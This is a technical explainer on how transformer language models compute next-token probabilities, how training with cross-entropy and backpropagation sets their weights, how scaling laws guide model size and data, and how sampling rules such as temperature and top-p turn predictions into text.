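Each neuron has a vector of input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, both fixed after training. Its activation $a_i$ depends on the input, and the neuron adds its output vector times this activation to the residual stream. For example, let $h$ be (1, 2), and take a neuron with input weights (1, 1), output vector (0.5, −1) and no added constant. Its activation is 3, so it adds (1.5, −3) to the stream. A neuron with input weights (−1, 0) would have an activation of zero and add nothing. (The letters $k$ and $v$ are a reminder that this resembles attention, with keys and values that are fixed weights instead of coming from other tokens.)

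In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what activates neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. One neuron responded to text that ended with a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and another to text about television shows. In the lower layers, the texts for a neuron often shared their last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. The students saw only the strongest examples, so the patterns may not explain weaker activations.

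Llama and most other recent models use a gated version of the block, called SwiGLU:

$$\text{FF}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of the maximum above, $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, and its activation is the product of the two results. The neuron still adds its activation times a fixed vector, but the activation can now be negative, so the neuron can also subtract a multiple of that vector.

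*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the number of neurons in each feed-forward block. Llama 3 8B has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons, and Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues traced a version of the Dallas question to particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A later section describes this work.

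### From the last vector to probabilities

After the last layer, the network normalises the vector at "is" once more and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each dot product is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token. The vocabulary vectors form the unembedding matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used the same weights for embedding and unembedding, but Llama 3 8B has a separate matrix for each.

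For an illustration, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the final vector is (2, 1). All the numbers here are invented. The softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities in the same way as it turned scores into attention weights:

$$P(x) = \frac{e^{z_x}}{\sum_{y \in V} e^{z_y}}$$

| Token | Token's vector | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | (1.5, 1) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 |
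| Dallas | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 |
| Houston | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 |

Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 10 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged. A lead of 2 makes "Austin" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as "Dallas", whatever the other logits are. (When a chatbot writes text, the software often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before it applies the softmax, as a later section explains.)

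The many unlikely tokens in a real vocabulary also matter. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and all the others have a logit of −5. Each is far less likely than "Houston", but together they take most of the probability and leave only about 6% for "Austin". If their logits were −10, "Austin" would get 77%. A confident prediction therefore needs very low logits for nearly the whole vocabulary. Unlike the count tables, the softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero.

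The logits can't vary independently, since the network computes 128,000 of them from only 4,096 numbers. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) presents a method that uses this dependence to estimate the length of a model's residual stream from the probabilities that a company's service returns. The method typically needs about 400 billion tokens' worth of queries per model.

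Because the final vector is a sum and a logit is a dot product, each logit is also a sum. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the logit for "Austin" is the sum of the contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each neuron. Geva and colleagues tested how directly single neurons predict the next token by comparing each neuron's output vector with the token vectors. In the upper layers, for up to 3.5% of neurons, the best match was the token that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but for most neurons the best match was a different token.

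They also found that a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least about 68% of cases, the token that best matched the whole layer's output was not the best match for any single neuron in it. The prediction usually comes from adding many contributions together, so a list of each neuron's best match would not be enough to explain it.

### Every position makes a prediction

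The network applies the same final step at every position, so the eight tokens of the prompt produce eight predictions. At the first "the", it predicts what follows "the". At "capital", it predicts what follows "the capital", where "of" is a likely continuation. Only the prediction at "is" uses the whole prompt as context, and a chatbot needs only that one to continue the text.

The causal mask makes the other seven predictions valid. The vector at "capital" depends only on "the capital", so the network can't use the word "of" to predict "of". For the same reason, adding words to the end of the prompt leaves the earlier vectors unchanged.

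The vector at each position is therefore used both to predict the next word and to supply keys and values to later positions. At "Dallas", for example, a layer can add information that doesn't help predict the next word but helps predict a later one.

The network also computes all eight positions at the same time. A recurrent network must finish "the" before starting on "capital", so a text of 8,000 tokens needs 8,000 steps in a row. A transformer can process all 8,000 in parallel, layer by layer. This is a great advantage in training, where the whole text is known in advance and every position provides a prediction to check. A model writing new text still has to produce tokens one at a time.

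### Counting weights and operations

The number of weights in Llama 3 8B can be calculated from its dimensions. In each layer, the matrices for queries and for the output of attention have 4,096 × 4,096 weights each. The matrices for keys and values have 4,096 × 1,024 each, because every four heads share one set of keys and values. Together, these four matrices have about 41.9 million weights. The three feed-forward matrices have 4,096 × 14,336 weights each, or about 176.2 million in total.

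| Part | Calculation | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 128,000 × 4,096 | 524.3 |
| Attention | 32 layers × 41.9 million | 1,342.2 |
| Feed-forward | 32 layers × 176.2 million | 5,637.1 |
| Unembedding | 128,000 × 4,096 | 524.3 |
| Total | | 8,027.9 |

Normalisation adds only about 0.3 million weights. The feed-forward blocks contain 70% of the weights, though explanations of the transformer often focus on attention.

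Each weight used in a calculation requires one multiplication and one addition. The embedding is only a lookup, so the network calculates with about 7.5 billion weights for each token, which takes about 15 billion operations. Comparing queries with keys and averaging the values adds 524,288 operations for every token in the context. This addition is negligible for the eight-token prompt, but it equals the work done with the weights at a context of about 28,600 tokens and is about 4.5 times that work at 128,000 tokens.

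Memory use grows with the context too. Since earlier keys and values don't change, the software can store and reuse them for each new token. In Llama 3 8B, they take 128 KiB per token if each number takes two bytes, or about 17 GB for a context of 128,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the weights take at the same precision.

### What differs between current models

Sun and colleagues write that most major models still use next-token prediction, a decoder-only transformer and normalisation before each block. The early Llama, Mistral and Qwen models compared in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), each with about 7 billion weights, also use RMSNorm, rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU. The companies behind the leading closed models publish few such details, so the evidence for this shared design comes mostly from open models.

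Some models change even the shared parts. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) describes how Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises after its blocks instead of before them. The model also normalises queries and keys, which keeps attention scores from growing too large and makes training more stable.

A bigger difference is the mixture of experts, which replaces one feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A small set of weights, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the network runs only those with the highest scores. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $g_e$ is the share that the router gives to expert $e$, the output is

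$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in T} g_e\,\text{FF}_e(h)$$

Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. As a result, it processes each token with only a little over 3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights. It can therefore store much more in its weights than an ordinary model that does the same amount of computation. It still needs memory for all 30.5 billion, because the next token may use different experts. Despite the name, nobody assigns a subject to each expert, and training sets the router's weights together with the rest.

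Attention varies even more, mainly because long contexts take a lot of memory. One common change is grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. Llama 3 8B uses it and stores 128 KiB of keys and values per token. If each of its 32 heads had its own, it would need 512 KiB, the same as the original LLaMA 7B. Qwen2.5-7B needs only 56 KiB.

DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one short vector. *LIMINAL* (2025) gives the size of this vector as 512 numbers, with 64 more for position. Storing separate keys and values for the model's 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer.

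Other models limit how far back attention can go in some layers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that three quarters of its model's layers can use only a window of 4,096 tokens, while the rest can use the whole context. Information from further back can still reach the prediction through the layers without this limit, or in stages from one window to the next.

Some designs replace attention in part of the network. Baptista and colleagues describe state-space models such as Mamba, which update a fixed-size summary as they move through the text. Their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, while full attention's computation grows with the square of the length. But a fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text, whereas attention keeps separate keys and values for each token. Hybrid models mix the two kinds of layer to try to get the benefits of both. The Qwen3.5 models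 do this with gated delta networks, which also keep a fixed-size summary.

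## How does training on text set the weights?

Before training, the weights are random numbers and the network's predictions are little better than guesses. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which slightly raises the probability the network gives to some real text. Each step requires a number that measures how bad a prediction was, and a way to calculate whether raising or lowering each of the billions of weights would reduce that number.

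### Cross-entropy loss

The number is the cross-entropy loss. At a single position, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell_t = -\log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The loss is 0 if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 1, 0.693 if it gave 0.5, and 4.605 if it gave 0.01. In the invented example where "Austin" got 0.844, the loss is 0.170 if the text continues with "Austin". An untrained network that gives 128,000 tokens roughly equal probabilities has a loss of about 11.8.

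The training program averages the loss over all positions. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the losses in a text add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. Reducing the average loss therefore makes the training corpus as a whole more probable under the model.

The training text needs no labels, because each token is the correct answer for the prediction made from the tokens before it. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave that token, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to "Houston" or to "refrigerator". It also doesn't depend on whether the text is true.

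### The gradient at the logits

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that affects the loss. Each slope is the change in the loss divided by the very small change in that number that caused it. If the slope is positive, a small decrease in the number reduces the loss.

For the logits, the gradient has a very simple form. Putting the softmax into the loss, with $y$ as the true next token, gives

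$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_{x \in V} e^{z_x}$$

The slope of the second term with respect to $z_x$ is $e^{z_x}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is just $P(x)$. The first term contributes −1 for the true token and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus 1 for the true token, and the predicted probability minus 0 for every other token. In the three-token example:

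| Token | Predicted probability | Target | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.844 | 1 | −0.156 |
| Dallas | 0.114 | 0 | 0.114 |
| Houston | 0.042 | 0 | 0.042 |

The loss falls if the logit for "Austin" rises and the logits for "Dallas" and "Houston" fall. Changing the logit for "Dallas" has more effect than changing the one for "Houston" because "Dallas" had a higher probability. All three slopes are small because the prediction was already good. If the text had continued with "Houston" instead, the loss would have been 3.17, and the slopes for "Austin", "Dallas" and "Houston" would have been 0.844, 0.114 and −0.958.

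### Backpropagation

Training can change the logits only by changing the weights the network uses to compute them. Backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight by working backward through the network from the logits, one operation at a time, using the chain rule of calculus (not the chain rule of probability).

The first step back is easy to do by hand. The final vector in the example was (2, 1), and each logit was the dot product of this vector with a token's own vector. The gradient for the "Austin" vector is therefore −0.156 × (2, 1), or about (−0.312, −0.156). The gradient for the final vector combines all three token vectors:

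$$-0.156 \times (1.5, 1) + 0.114 \times (1, 0) + 0.042 \times (0, 1) = (-0.120, -0.114)$$

Both numbers in the final vector should go up.

The final vector is a sum of everything the blocks added to the residual stream so, leaving normalisation aside, this gradient applies directly to every block's output. Suppose the last layer contains the neuron from the previous section, with input (1, 2), activation 3 and output vector (0.5, −1). The slope for its activation is (−0.120 × 0.5) + (−0.114 × −1) = 0.054, so this neuron made the prediction slightly worse. The gradient for its output vector is 3 × (−0.120, −0.114), and the gradient for its input weights is 0.054 × (1, 2). A neuron with an activation of zero gets no gradient from this position. For earlier layers, backpropagation also adds the effects that went through later blocks. Attention carries the gradient back to earlier tokens, such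 as "Dallas", and their embeddings.

One backward pass gives the slope for every weight, whereas testing the weights separately would take billions of runs of the network. By a common estimate, training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations in total. For each weight and token, the forward pass takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes four.

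### Batches and optimiser steps

The optimiser is the part of the training program that changes the weights. The simplest version, stochastic gradient descent, moves each weight against its slope:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ is a weight, $g$ is its slope, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number the developers choose. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the "Austin" vector from (1.5, 1) to about (1.531, 1.016). Updating only the three token vectors raises the probability of "Austin" from 0.844 to 0.860.

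A step based on one sentence may improve predictions about Texas but worsen predictions about cooking, so the program averages the gradient over a batch of many texts before each step. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used about half a million tokens per step for a model with 778 million weights, so a run on 68 billion tokens took roughly 130,000 steps. The learning rate rose gradually at the start, stayed constant, and then fell over the last 20% of training. The training program also capped the size of the gradient, which prevents one strange batch from undoing earlier progress.

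Most developers use a more elaborate optimiser than the formula above. Baptista and colleagues name Adam as a widely used one. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's slope and a running average $v$ of the slope's square, and its step is roughly

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes the steps for weights with small slopes about the same size as the steps for weights with large slopes. If a weight's slope keeps changing sign, $m$ stays near zero and the weight hardly changes. Huang and colleagues used a version of Adam only for the embeddings and the unembedding matrix. For the other matrices, they used a variant of Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each matrix as a whole.

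### Why the context is always the true text

Early in training, the network might predict "refrigerator" after "the capital of". The training program measures the loss, then uses the real text, "the capital of the", as context for the next prediction. It never feeds the network's guesses back in. This is called teacher forcing.

During training, the model predicts each token from the true source text rather than from its own earlier predictions. One reason is that the answers only fit the true context. In the source text, "state" comes after "the capital of the". If the context were "the capital of refrigerator", the text would offer no evidence about what should come next. The other reason is that the network can process all positions in parallel, which is faster, only if the whole text is known in advance. As Baptista and colleagues note, this kind of training doesn't require the model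 to generate any text, whereas reinforcement learning (covered in a later section) requires it at every step.

The disadvantage is a mismatch between training and use. A chatbot's context includes tokens the model produced, including its mistakes, and pretraining only partly prepares it for this. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that critics often confuse the training setting with the use setting. A later section covers whether teacher forcing makes models worse at planning.

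### Why the loss has a floor

In the three-sentence corpus from the first section, "I" comes before "am" twice and before "do" once. No model that only has the word "I" to go on can predict all three correctly with certainty. The best it can do is to match the frequencies:

| P(am) | P(do) | Average loss | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.637 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.057 |
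| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.838 | 0.201 |

The count table is therefore also the solution to a training problem, since it has the lowest loss of any bigram model on the corpus it was counted from. The same result follows from the gradient, because the slope of the loss for the "am" logit, averaged over the three cases, is the predicted probability minus the observed frequency of 2/3, which is zero exactly when the two match.

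In general, let $q(x)$ be the true probability of $x$ in a given context and $p(x)$ the model's. The expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}}_{\text{divergence of the model}}$$

The entropy depends only on the text. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Training can reduce only the divergence, so the loss can't go below the entropy, however large the model is. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) states that the loss for whole sequences is also the entropy plus the divergence.

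The floor on the loss depends on the text and on how much context the model has. On the training corpus it is close to zero, because most long contexts occur there only once and so have only one continuation. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) uses this point to argue for formulas in which the loss can approach zero. But a model could reach that floor by memorising the corpus, without learning that "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" could continue in ways the corpus doesn't contain. Researchers therefore usually judge a model by its loss on held-out text.

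### Perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers also report the loss as perplexity, the score used for the counting models in the first section. Perplexity is $e$ to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.693 is a perplexity of 2. Both numbers are averages per token, so they are hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same text, and each prediction covers more of it.

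Bits per byte solves this by dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

Dividing the loss by $\ln 2$ (0.693) converts it from natural logarithms to bits. At 4.35 bytes per token, a loss of 2.0 is 0.66 bits per byte.

### Prediction and compression

"Bits" here has its ordinary meaning. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, and the compressed file takes almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a single number between 0 and 1. It starts with the whole range and repeatedly narrows it to the slice for the next word, where each word's slice is as wide as its probability. With the bigram table from the first section, "I am Sam"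 goes like this:

| Next word | Probability | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2/3 | 0 to 0.667 |
| am | 2/3 | 0 to 0.444 |
| Sam | 1/2 | 0 to 0.222 |
| (end) | 1/2 | 0.111 to 0.222 |

The final range has a width of 1/9, the probability of the sentence. The binary digits 0010 stand for the numbers from 0.125 to 0.1875, which all lie inside that range, so these four bits are enough to encode the sentence. As ordinary text, it takes 64 bits. To decode the four bits, a program with the same table finds the word whose slice contains the number, writes down that word, and repeats the process within the slice. A more probable text has a wider final range and needs fewer bits. The ideal length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, which is 3.17 bits here.

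Delétang and colleagues tested this on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reduced them to 32.3% of their original size, and Llama 2 7B reduced them to 8.9%, even though it compressed each 2,048-byte chunk separately. The file dates from 2006, so Llama 2 had probably trained on much of the same text. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that trained mainly on text, also compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG. Its weights did not change during the test, so it must have picked up the patterns in each image from the context.

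These figures leave out the model itself, which the decoder also needs. Llama 2 7B takes about 14 billion bytes, so including it makes the compressed file about 14 times the size of the original billion bytes of Wikipedia. A small transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on part of Wikipedia, still compresses the text to 17.7% of its original size with its weights included. Large models save space only when compressing very large amounts of text.

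### How well people predict text

In 1951, when people were still the best available predictors of English, Shannon asked them to guess a text letter by letter and used the results to set bounds on the entropy of English. With 100 letters of context, he put it between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) points out that training now essentially optimises a model's performance at this guessing game.

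Researchers tested four language models on Shannon's guessing game. Shannon had thought that more context would stop helping after about 100 characters, but on web text the models' loss was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. On poetry it seemed to level off. The researchers also followed one model during training and found that it learned to use nearby text quickly and distant text much more slowly.

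A measured loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy, because a better model might reach a lower loss. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports a lowest loss on recent text of 0.48 bits per byte (0.334 in natural logarithms), from the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is below Shannon's lower bound but does not contradict it, because the model can use far more than 100 letters of context and the texts are different.

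*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with models. Sixty people went through web text one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset, and a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and were still right only 26% to 32% of the time.

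The participants had to guess exact tokens without having studied the tokenizer, which may have hurt their performance. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only whole-word tokens, but this also removed many rare names, which a model may know better than a person.

People can't write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment estimated their perplexity indirectly. In each trial, participants (54 in total) saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by the small model GPT-2, and rated how likely each was to be real. The ratios between these ratings are enough to estimate the probability a person gives the true token. People did worse than GPT-2 by this measure, but the result is less certain than the first experiment's because some participants found the scoring confusing, and people who understand a text well can still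 be bad at putting numbers on their confidence.

Both experiments used models that are now old, so the gap has probably widened. The results don't show that GPT-2 understood the texts better than people did. Someone can write well by finding one good continuation, but predicting well requires spreading probability over all the plausible ones, including names and phrases that few people would know.

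### Scaling laws

The loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, so developers can use small runs to plan large ones. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fits their losses with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

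$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is meant to be the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited training.

Researchers have tried to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that with ten times the computation, developers should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at about the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling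 Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to the 2020 study's use of very small models and its omission of embeddings from the count of weights.

The published formula itself was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best ratio of tokens to weights in three ways, and the formula implied about 70 tokens per weight while the other two methods implied about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

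| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The new version also gives about 20 tokens per weight. One of the lead authors confirmed that the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged its errors when it should have added them. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the predictions worse.

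With the refitted numbers, the trade-off is easy to calculate:

| Weights and tokens | Tokens per weight | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion, 300 billion (Gopher) | 1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 8 billion, 15 trillion (as in Llama 3 8B) | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |

Gopher had too little text for its size. The last row applies the formula to a much later model, which trained on different text, so the row only illustrates the trade-off. That model takes more computation to train than Chinchilla ($6ND$ is 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, against 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>), but its predicted loss is still higher.

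Developers train such models anyway because Hoffmann and colleagues counted only the computation used in training when they calculated the optimum. A model with 8 billion weights needs about a ninth as much computation for every token it reads or writes as one with 70 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this makes the extra training worthwhile if millions of people will use the model. The figure of 20 tokens per weight is therefore mostly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 base models and found a median of about 1,040 tokens per weight for ordinary models with 1 to 10 billion weights, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

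### Where the formula fails

Such long training runs are also where the formula is least accurate. It adds the two terms independently, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that in practice a larger model benefits more from extra text. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

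$$L(N, D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$, this is the 2022 formula. On one of their two sets of training runs, they fitted both formulas to smaller runs and predicted the loss of three much larger ones. The average error was 5.2% for the old formula and 0.7% for the new one. On the other set, the errors on this test were similar (2.5% and 2.3%), but the new formula was clearly better for shorter extrapolations.

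No version gives a reliable value for $E$. Huang and colleagues fitted a similar formula only to smaller models, and it predicted the losses of their 778-million-weight model to within 0.3%. But their best value for $E$ was 0.5, the lowest they had allowed, and without that limit it fell to between 0 and 0.3 with no loss of accuracy. The measured losses were all above 2, so very different values of $E$ fit them equally well. At 4.5 bytes per token, DeepSeek's 0.334 per byte would be about 1.5 per token, which is below both values of $E$ in the table of fits, though on different text. Scaling laws are useful for predicting the next model's loss, but they are weak evidence about how predictable language ultimately is.

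### The training text of an open model

Few companies describe their training text in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data as well as the weights of its Olmo models. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its main stage, or more than 800 per weight. It then trained on another 150 billion tokens in two shorter stages, one of which prepared it for long contexts. Post-training for the whole Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens.

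*Olmo 3* explains how the developers chose text for the main stage, which takes over 90% of the computation. They included only sources large enough to make a difference among trillions of tokens and saved small but valuable ones for the next stage. They also left out most material that resembles test questions, partly because it affects test scores so strongly that it hides the effects of other sources.

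Other open models, including the earlier OLMo 2, use much the same kinds of sources. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes how OLMo 2's developers selected web pages and code. They removed duplicates from a large collection of web pages, scored the rest with a small classifier and kept the top 10%. They took code only from GitHub projects that at least two users had starred, and dropped any file in which a single word made up more than 30% of the tokens. These choices affect what the model predicts because the loss measures its fit only to the selected text.

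The smaller OLMo 2 models went through their text once, while the largest, with 32 billion weights, went through the collection one and a half times, for a total of 6 trillion tokens. Repetition is becoming more common as good text runs short. Baptista and colleagues cite an estimate that the web holds about 3,100 trillion tokens of human-written text and that training could need all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Repeated text helps a model less than new text does, but the difference is small at first. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, four passes through the same text helped as much as one pass through 3.0 to 3.9 times as much new text.

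## How do single predictions become a whole text?

To write a text, software runs the network, picks one token from its probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. After "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the software might pick "Austin", then a full stop, then the special token that marks the end of an answer. It stops when it picks that token or when the text reaches a length limit. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network runs once for every token, so a difficult token gets no more computation than an easy one.

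The network only supplies the probabilities. A separate rule, written in a few lines of ordinary code with no weights, picks the token. In the three-token example from earlier, "Austin" had a probability of 0.844, "Dallas" 0.114 and "Houston" 0.042. The simplest rule, sampling, draws a random number between 0 and 1. It picks "Austin" if the number is below 0.844, "Dallas" if it is between 0.844 and 0.958, and "Houston" if it is higher. By the chain rule, sampling this way at every step produces each whole text with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. With the bigram table from the first section, one text in nine would be "I am Sam", on average.

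Sampling picks the wrong city about 16% of the time here, even though the network gives the right one a much higher probability. When that happens, the wrong token stays in the context, and the network has to continue from "the capital of the state containing Dallas is Dallas". It can't delete the mistake, but it can still write a correction after it.

### Temperature

Developers can make the choice more or less random by dividing every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

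$$P_T(x) = \frac{e^{z_x/T}}{\sum_{y \in V} e^{z_y/T}}$$

With the logits 4, 2 and 1, this gives:

| Temperature | Austin | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

The score for "Austin" is 2 higher than the score for "Dallas", so "Austin" is $e^{2/T}$ times as probable. That is about 55 times at a temperature of 0.5 and 2.7 times at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature never changes which tokens are more probable than others. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software instead always picks the most probable token, a rule called greedy choice.

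### Top-k and top-p

Other rules remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability is at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as "nucleus sampling". Both rules then divide the remaining probabilities by their sum so they add up to one again.

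| Rule | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.881, 0.119, 0 | 0.731, 0.269, 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.881, 0.119, 0 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 |

At temperature 1, "Austin" and "Dallas" have a combined probability of 0.958, so top-p drops "Houston". At temperature 2, their combined probability is only 0.860, so top-p keeps all three.

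Removing unlikely tokens helps because there are many of them and their small probabilities add up. If unsuitable tokens together have a 1% probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Holtzman and colleagues found that unlikely tokens get too much probability overall, and blamed this for the incoherence of text sampled without removing any tokens. One of their samples, about stranded whales, mentions a migration of "umidauda", a word that doesn't exist.

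Top-k works poorly in some contexts because $k$ is fixed while the number of reasonable tokens varies. Only a few make sense after "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", but hundreds do after "she opened the door and saw a". A small $k$ removes good options in the second case, and a large one keeps bad options in the first.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* that all these rules amount to sampling from an adjusted set of probabilities. Greedy choice, for example, sets every probability except the highest to zero.

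### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

Greedy choice can get stuck in a loop. With the bigram table, it starts with "I am". "Sam" and the end mark then tie at 1/2, and after "Sam", "I" and the end mark also tie at 1/2. If greedy choice picks the word at each tie, it repeats "I am Sam" without end. Sampling would have a 50% chance of stopping at each tie.

Unlike a bigram model, a transformer has the whole text in its context, but it can loop too. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million weights, continue the openings of web documents by up to 200 tokens. They generated 5,000 texts with each rule and counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

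| Rule | Perplexity | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Beam search keeps several partial texts (16 here) and extends the best ones, to find a more probable text than greedy choice does. Its output still repeated itself in over a quarter of cases, so a better search for the most probable text doesn't solve the repetition problem.

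The perplexities show that human text is much less predictable to the model than greedy text, but more predictable than plainly sampled text. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns low probability. They also found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another, even for most phrases made of random words. Once repeating the phrase is the most probable continuation, greedy choice keeps repeating it. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), this loop continues until something external, such as a length limit, ends it.

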